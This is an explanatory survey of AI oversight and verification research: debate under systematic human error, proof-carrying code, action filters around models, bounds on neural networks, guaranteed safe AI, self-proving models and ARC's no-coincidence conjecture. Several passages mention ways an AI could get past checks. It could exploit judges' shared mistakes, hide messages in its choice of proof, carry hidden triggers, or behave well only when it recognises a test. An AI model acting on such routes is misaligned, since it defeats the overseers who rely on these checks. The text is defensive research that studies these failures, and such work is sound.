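People are less consistent than an oracle, which by definition always gives the same, correct answer to the same question. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

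Asking more people reduces errors that are independent. If each of eleven reviewers has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all eleven share a misconception that affects 10% of the questions, the majority gets those questions wrong. Spot-checks can't reveal such errors either, because the overseer compares the AI's answers with answers from the same people. On those questions, an AI would pass by predicting people's mistakes and fail by giving the true answer.

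In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a debate protocol that tolerates some errors of this kind. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may pick any questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which answers, up to that fraction, are wrong.

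The words "all questions" are a problem because debaters choose which questions reach the judge. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but if most of that 1% are about subtle statistics, every debate could end on a question of that kind. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this mismatch, but this would still assume that people get most of those questions right.

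Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and restoring it whenever someone needs to know whether a question is in the set. This again uses rewinding to hold a debater to a single strategy. The overseer can then test Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers he would reject, and Irving thinks this could be very hard.

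In a comment, Wei Dai raised a problem for honest debaters. Suppose the debate is about whether one program halts, and the oracle can answer this for any program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule every answer Alice needs. The same might happen in a debate about one contract, since the questions about it are a tiny fraction of everything people could be asked. A protocol that guards against errors anywhere may therefore leave Alice unable to prove much about anything specific.

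Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that, for some questions, a larger team with more time and expertise can produce better answers, which the overseer can use to estimate how often the usual judges are wrong. Otherwise, he suggested, she could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this second option isn't very good, since it sets ε near the highest value that still allows useful work, without measuring how often people are actually wrong.

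## When can behaviour be made checkable?

Unless NP = coNP, no system of short certificates can cover every safe policy. But an overseer can choose to accept only policies that come with a proof she can check, and reject the rest, even though some of them are safe. How practical this is depends on how hard it is to build a useful policy that also has such a proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The kernel of an operating system sometimes has to run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed making whoever supplies the program prove that it is safe:

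1. The recipient publishes a safety rule, such as "the program may read only from this array".
2. The producer writes the program, along with a proof that every run obeys the rule.
3. The recipient's software derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.

For example, suppose a program adds up an array of n numbers, stored at positions 0 to n − 1. It starts with i = 0. As long as i < n, it reads the number at position i and then increases i by 1. The producer supplies the invariant "i is at least 0", and the formula has three parts:

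- At the start, i is at least 0.
- If i is at least 0 and less than n, position i is inside the array.
- If i is at least 0 and less than n, then i + 1 is also at least 0.

Each part is easy to prove, and together they cover every possible array. An array of 100 64-bit numbers can have 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ different contents, but nobody has to test any of them. If the programmer had written "i ≤ n" by mistake, the producer couldn't prove the second part, because position n is outside the array.

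The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone has altered it. An alteration will usually change the formula, so the old proof will no longer match it. If an altered program still passes the check, it still satisfies the rule.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on four packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and a typical proof was about three times as long as the code. The checker took up about five pages and needed at most 2.4 milliseconds per filter. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones under the standard method, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran.

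These filters contained no loops, so they needed no invariants. Necula considered finding invariants the main difficulty in general, and thought the approach was unlikely to scale to realistically sized programs unless compilers could generate the proofs.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* points out that the recipient also has to trust the checker and the formal statement of the rule. A packet filter that never reads the wrong memory can still let through the wrong messages, which is another example of the specification gap.

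### Changing the program so that it has a proof

Some programs can't be proved safe as they stand. Suppose a program reads position k of an array, where k comes from a stranger's message. Nothing guarantees that k is inside the array. But the producer can add a test that skips the read if k is out of range, and the proof is then trivial. The test takes a little time, and the program has to do something sensible when it skips a read.

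The same test works if a neural network chooses k. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even if the network has billions of weights and a hidden trigger. An overseer can likewise put a model inside a small program that tests each action the model proposes and blocks the forbidden ones. There can then be a short certificate that the whole system never deletes files without permission, even if there is none that the model never tries to.

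This works only if the overseer has a quick and reliable test for forbidden actions and the model can't act without passing it. Doing nothing must also be safe, which isn't true of a system steering a car. And testing actions one at a time won't prevent harm that builds up from many permitted steps, as in the hypothetical catastrophe with 100 preconditions.

AI has made proofs about software easier to produce than they were in 1997. Breitner, for example, had AI help with his verified kernel, con-leche. But someone still has to say what the software should do, and the experiments with AI-written tests and checkers suggest that models are less reliable at this.

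For some tasks, the specification is already available. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of translating a program from C into Rust. The main requirement is that the new program does the same as the old one, although "the same" can be complicated to define when the two programs have very different structures. The developer can also require that the translation has no security holes of certain kinds. When a program is written from scratch to meet users' needs, there is no old version to compare it with.

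### Proving bounds on a neural network

We can sometimes prove something about the network itself. Reluplex did this by splitting the problem into cases according to which units were on. Bound propagation, which takes less computation, starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit in turn.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x). Each of the two units gives a value between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output is between 0.8 and 1.2. This proves that the output never exceeds 1.5 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

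It doesn't prove that the output never exceeds 1.1, although this is also true. The real output is always exactly 1, because whenever one unit's value goes up, the other's goes down by the same amount. The method loses this connection when it treats the two ranges separately. There are two ways to get a tighter bound:

- Split the range. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the units give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6, so the output is at most 1.1. The other half gives the same bound.
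- Keep track of formulas instead of plain ranges. Both units are on throughout, so they output x and 1 − x, which add up to 1.

The second method has to approximate when a unit could be on or off. If a unit's total z is between −1 and 3, its output max(0, z) is never more than 3(z + 1)/4. This line is exact at both ends but too high in between, giving 0.75 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors can grow over many layers until the final range is too wide to prove anything. The overseer can split the range further, but she may need an exponential number of pieces, as expected for a coNP-complete problem.

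The record of ranges is a certificate, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. It proves that if the inputs are within certain limits, the outputs are within certain limits too. This is useful for a collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are distances and speeds. It is much less useful for a language model, because rewording a request may change many of the numbers that represent it, and no known range of output numbers corresponds to good advice.

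Another approach is to build proofs from an understanding of how a network works internally. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which considers larger problems and models, Gross and others obtained stronger guarantees this way, but their method did not yet scale to problems and models of that size.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Bounds on outputs don't show what will happen when someone acts on them. A proof that a system won't harm anyone therefore needs a description of the world as well as of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three components, and call the result guaranteed safe AI:

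- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which of these effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI must then show that the risk from each sequence it accepts is below a conservative limit.

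The paper ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and expert-audited models, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to read. The paper says that strong guarantees need a verifier from the top three of its eleven levels.

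Its definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser, because it also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Such a guarantee may be of little practical use. For example, a search through every 100-bit input satisfies this condition but would take too long to finish.

A proof about the world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI is safe for n steps. According to the paper, the AI is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

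Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

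The first reply is right if the uncertainty is well calibrated. The second is weaker because an AI may understand the world in a way that nobody can extract or audit. The AI also only has to find one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The third is true but doesn't make the assumptions any easier to check. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) argues that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use, because errors can also come from the system's observations, memory, planning or later updates.

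People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. Instead of predicting what each person will do, the world model can list a set of things they might do, and the verifier can check that the AI is safe whichever of them happens. This requirement may be too strict. For example, it might be possible to prove that a car is safe whatever nearby pedestrians do only if the car barely moves.

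The specification raises similar problems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model the consequences of the advice. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once an AI optimises for it.

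The paper replies that most other approaches also have to formalise what an AI should aim for, and that AI could help to write and criticise specifications. It also suggests defining safety for a whole system when it is hard to define for one part. For instance, it is easier to define formally what counts as hitting a pedestrian than what counts as recognising one.

The proposal looks most practical for narrow systems. The paper's near-term examples include computers that provably allow logins only with the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places. It also recommends monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong while the AI runs, and keeping a backup controller ready to take over. A developer could have the AI verified for a limited period and require a new check before it continues.

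Other researchers hope that agents can learn models suitable for proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while also building a simpler, symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that such a simplification introduces, but the combined system is still a proposal.

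### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) have a more modest goal in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They train a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed, hand-written verifier that this particular answer is correct.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Take 8051 and 6059, and suppose the model answers 83. As a proof, it supplies the numbers −3 and 4, and the verifier can check that:

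- 83 divides both 8051 and 6059.
- (−3) × 8051 + 4 × 6059 = 83.

Any number that divides both 8051 and 6059 also divides the left side of this equation, so it must divide 83 and can't be larger than 83. If the model had answered 1, it couldn't have found a proof, because any sum of multiples of 8051 and 6059 is a multiple of 83.

The researchers trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways. One was imitation of example answers with valid proofs. Another was a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which they used after imitation because it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

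| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier is sound for every question and every model, and in this experiment it never accepts a wrong answer. The 96% is only an average over questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions, the model might prove far fewer of its answers, but the verifier would still reject the wrong ones.

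Users can therefore rely on each answer that passes, even if they don't trust the model. However, the verifier rejects some correct answers, about 2.6% of the total for the best model in the table. Users also learn nothing about what the model does when nobody runs the verifier. A model could use its choice of proof to send messages, because many pairs of numbers prove the same answer. For example, 70 and −93 also prove that the answer is 83.

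In theory, the claim that a policy is safe has an interactive proof if the policy is a circuit. But a model trained to give such proofs has to learn from successful ones, and nobody knows an efficient way to produce them for every safe policy. Amit and colleagues point to interactive proofs with efficient provers for some easier problems, such as those solvable in polynomial time with little memory. However, their current method needs a separate model for each kind of question.

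### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that there is a reason for every apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, he would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits. If the conjecture is true, some surprising claims about a circuit's behaviour always have short explanations.

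The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be this claim:

*No input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.*

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads C and a string π, such that:

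- If P(C) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

P(C) is the behaviour claim that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. An input that does is a violation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. If C behaves like a random rearrangement of all possible strings, each of these inputs has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a violation, so C should have about 2ⁿ violations. The chance of having none is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, C should have about 1,000 violations, and the chance of having none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

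So if P(C) is true, the circuit probably has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit satisfies P, because an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The string π could contain this explanation.

Deciding whether P(C) is true is coNP-hard. The conjecture can still propose that every true case has a short explanation, because it allows V to accept some circuits that violate P. V must accept every circuit that satisfies P, given the right string. If V also had to reject all circuits that violate P, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

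An explanation that V accepts therefore does not guarantee safety. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The expected number of violations among the scrambled strings is about one, so P is true for about 37% of such circuits. V must accept all of these, but their only visible structure may be the n untouched bits. If V accepts on that basis, it will also accept the other 63%, which do have violations. An overseer who needs to rule out violations would need a stronger check.

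The Alignment Research Center is interested in the conjecture because trained neural networks also have surprising properties, such as predicting their training data far better than a random network would. If every such surprise has a structural explanation, a computer might use that explanation to estimate how likely the network is to do something catastrophic, even if no person could understand the explanation. The conjecture is only about one property of reversible circuits, so extending it to neural networks takes a further step.

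### Where the conjecture stands

There is weak evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the center, reports that when he and his colleagues generated small circuits that satisfy P, it was obvious from looking at them why they did. Small circuits may be easier to explain than large ones, though. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given an extra assumption, a weaker form of the conjecture would imply much stronger ones. The center thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit satisfies P by chance. Researchers might still find an algorithm V that appears to work.

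*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center overview that appears to date from 2026, says the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It says that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

An explanation may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing to an efficient observer except the program's output on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network wouldn't reveal its structure. But whoever did the scrambling could explain the network by supplying the original program and a record of the random choices used to scramble it. The center similarly plans to watch a network's training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

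In much of its recent work, including *Competing with sampling*, the center is looking for a method that estimates a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. The method must never assume that untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

The overview illustrates this rule with the problem of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. A sampling method would estimate 52% for all of them. The center's kind of method starts from a presumed 50% and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked, so its estimate hardly changes. This estimate would be poor if the numbers had some structure that the method didn't account for, and the explanations are supposed to supply that structure. Under the same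 rule, a long series of passed tests would not make an AI look safe if it behaves well only when it recognises a test.

The center has a method that, averaged over random weights, beats sampling for simple networks whose inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Trained networks are harder because their weights aren't random and their inputs in practice don't follow a simple formula. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good or catastrophic. According to the overview, this is the most neglected part of the center's agenda.
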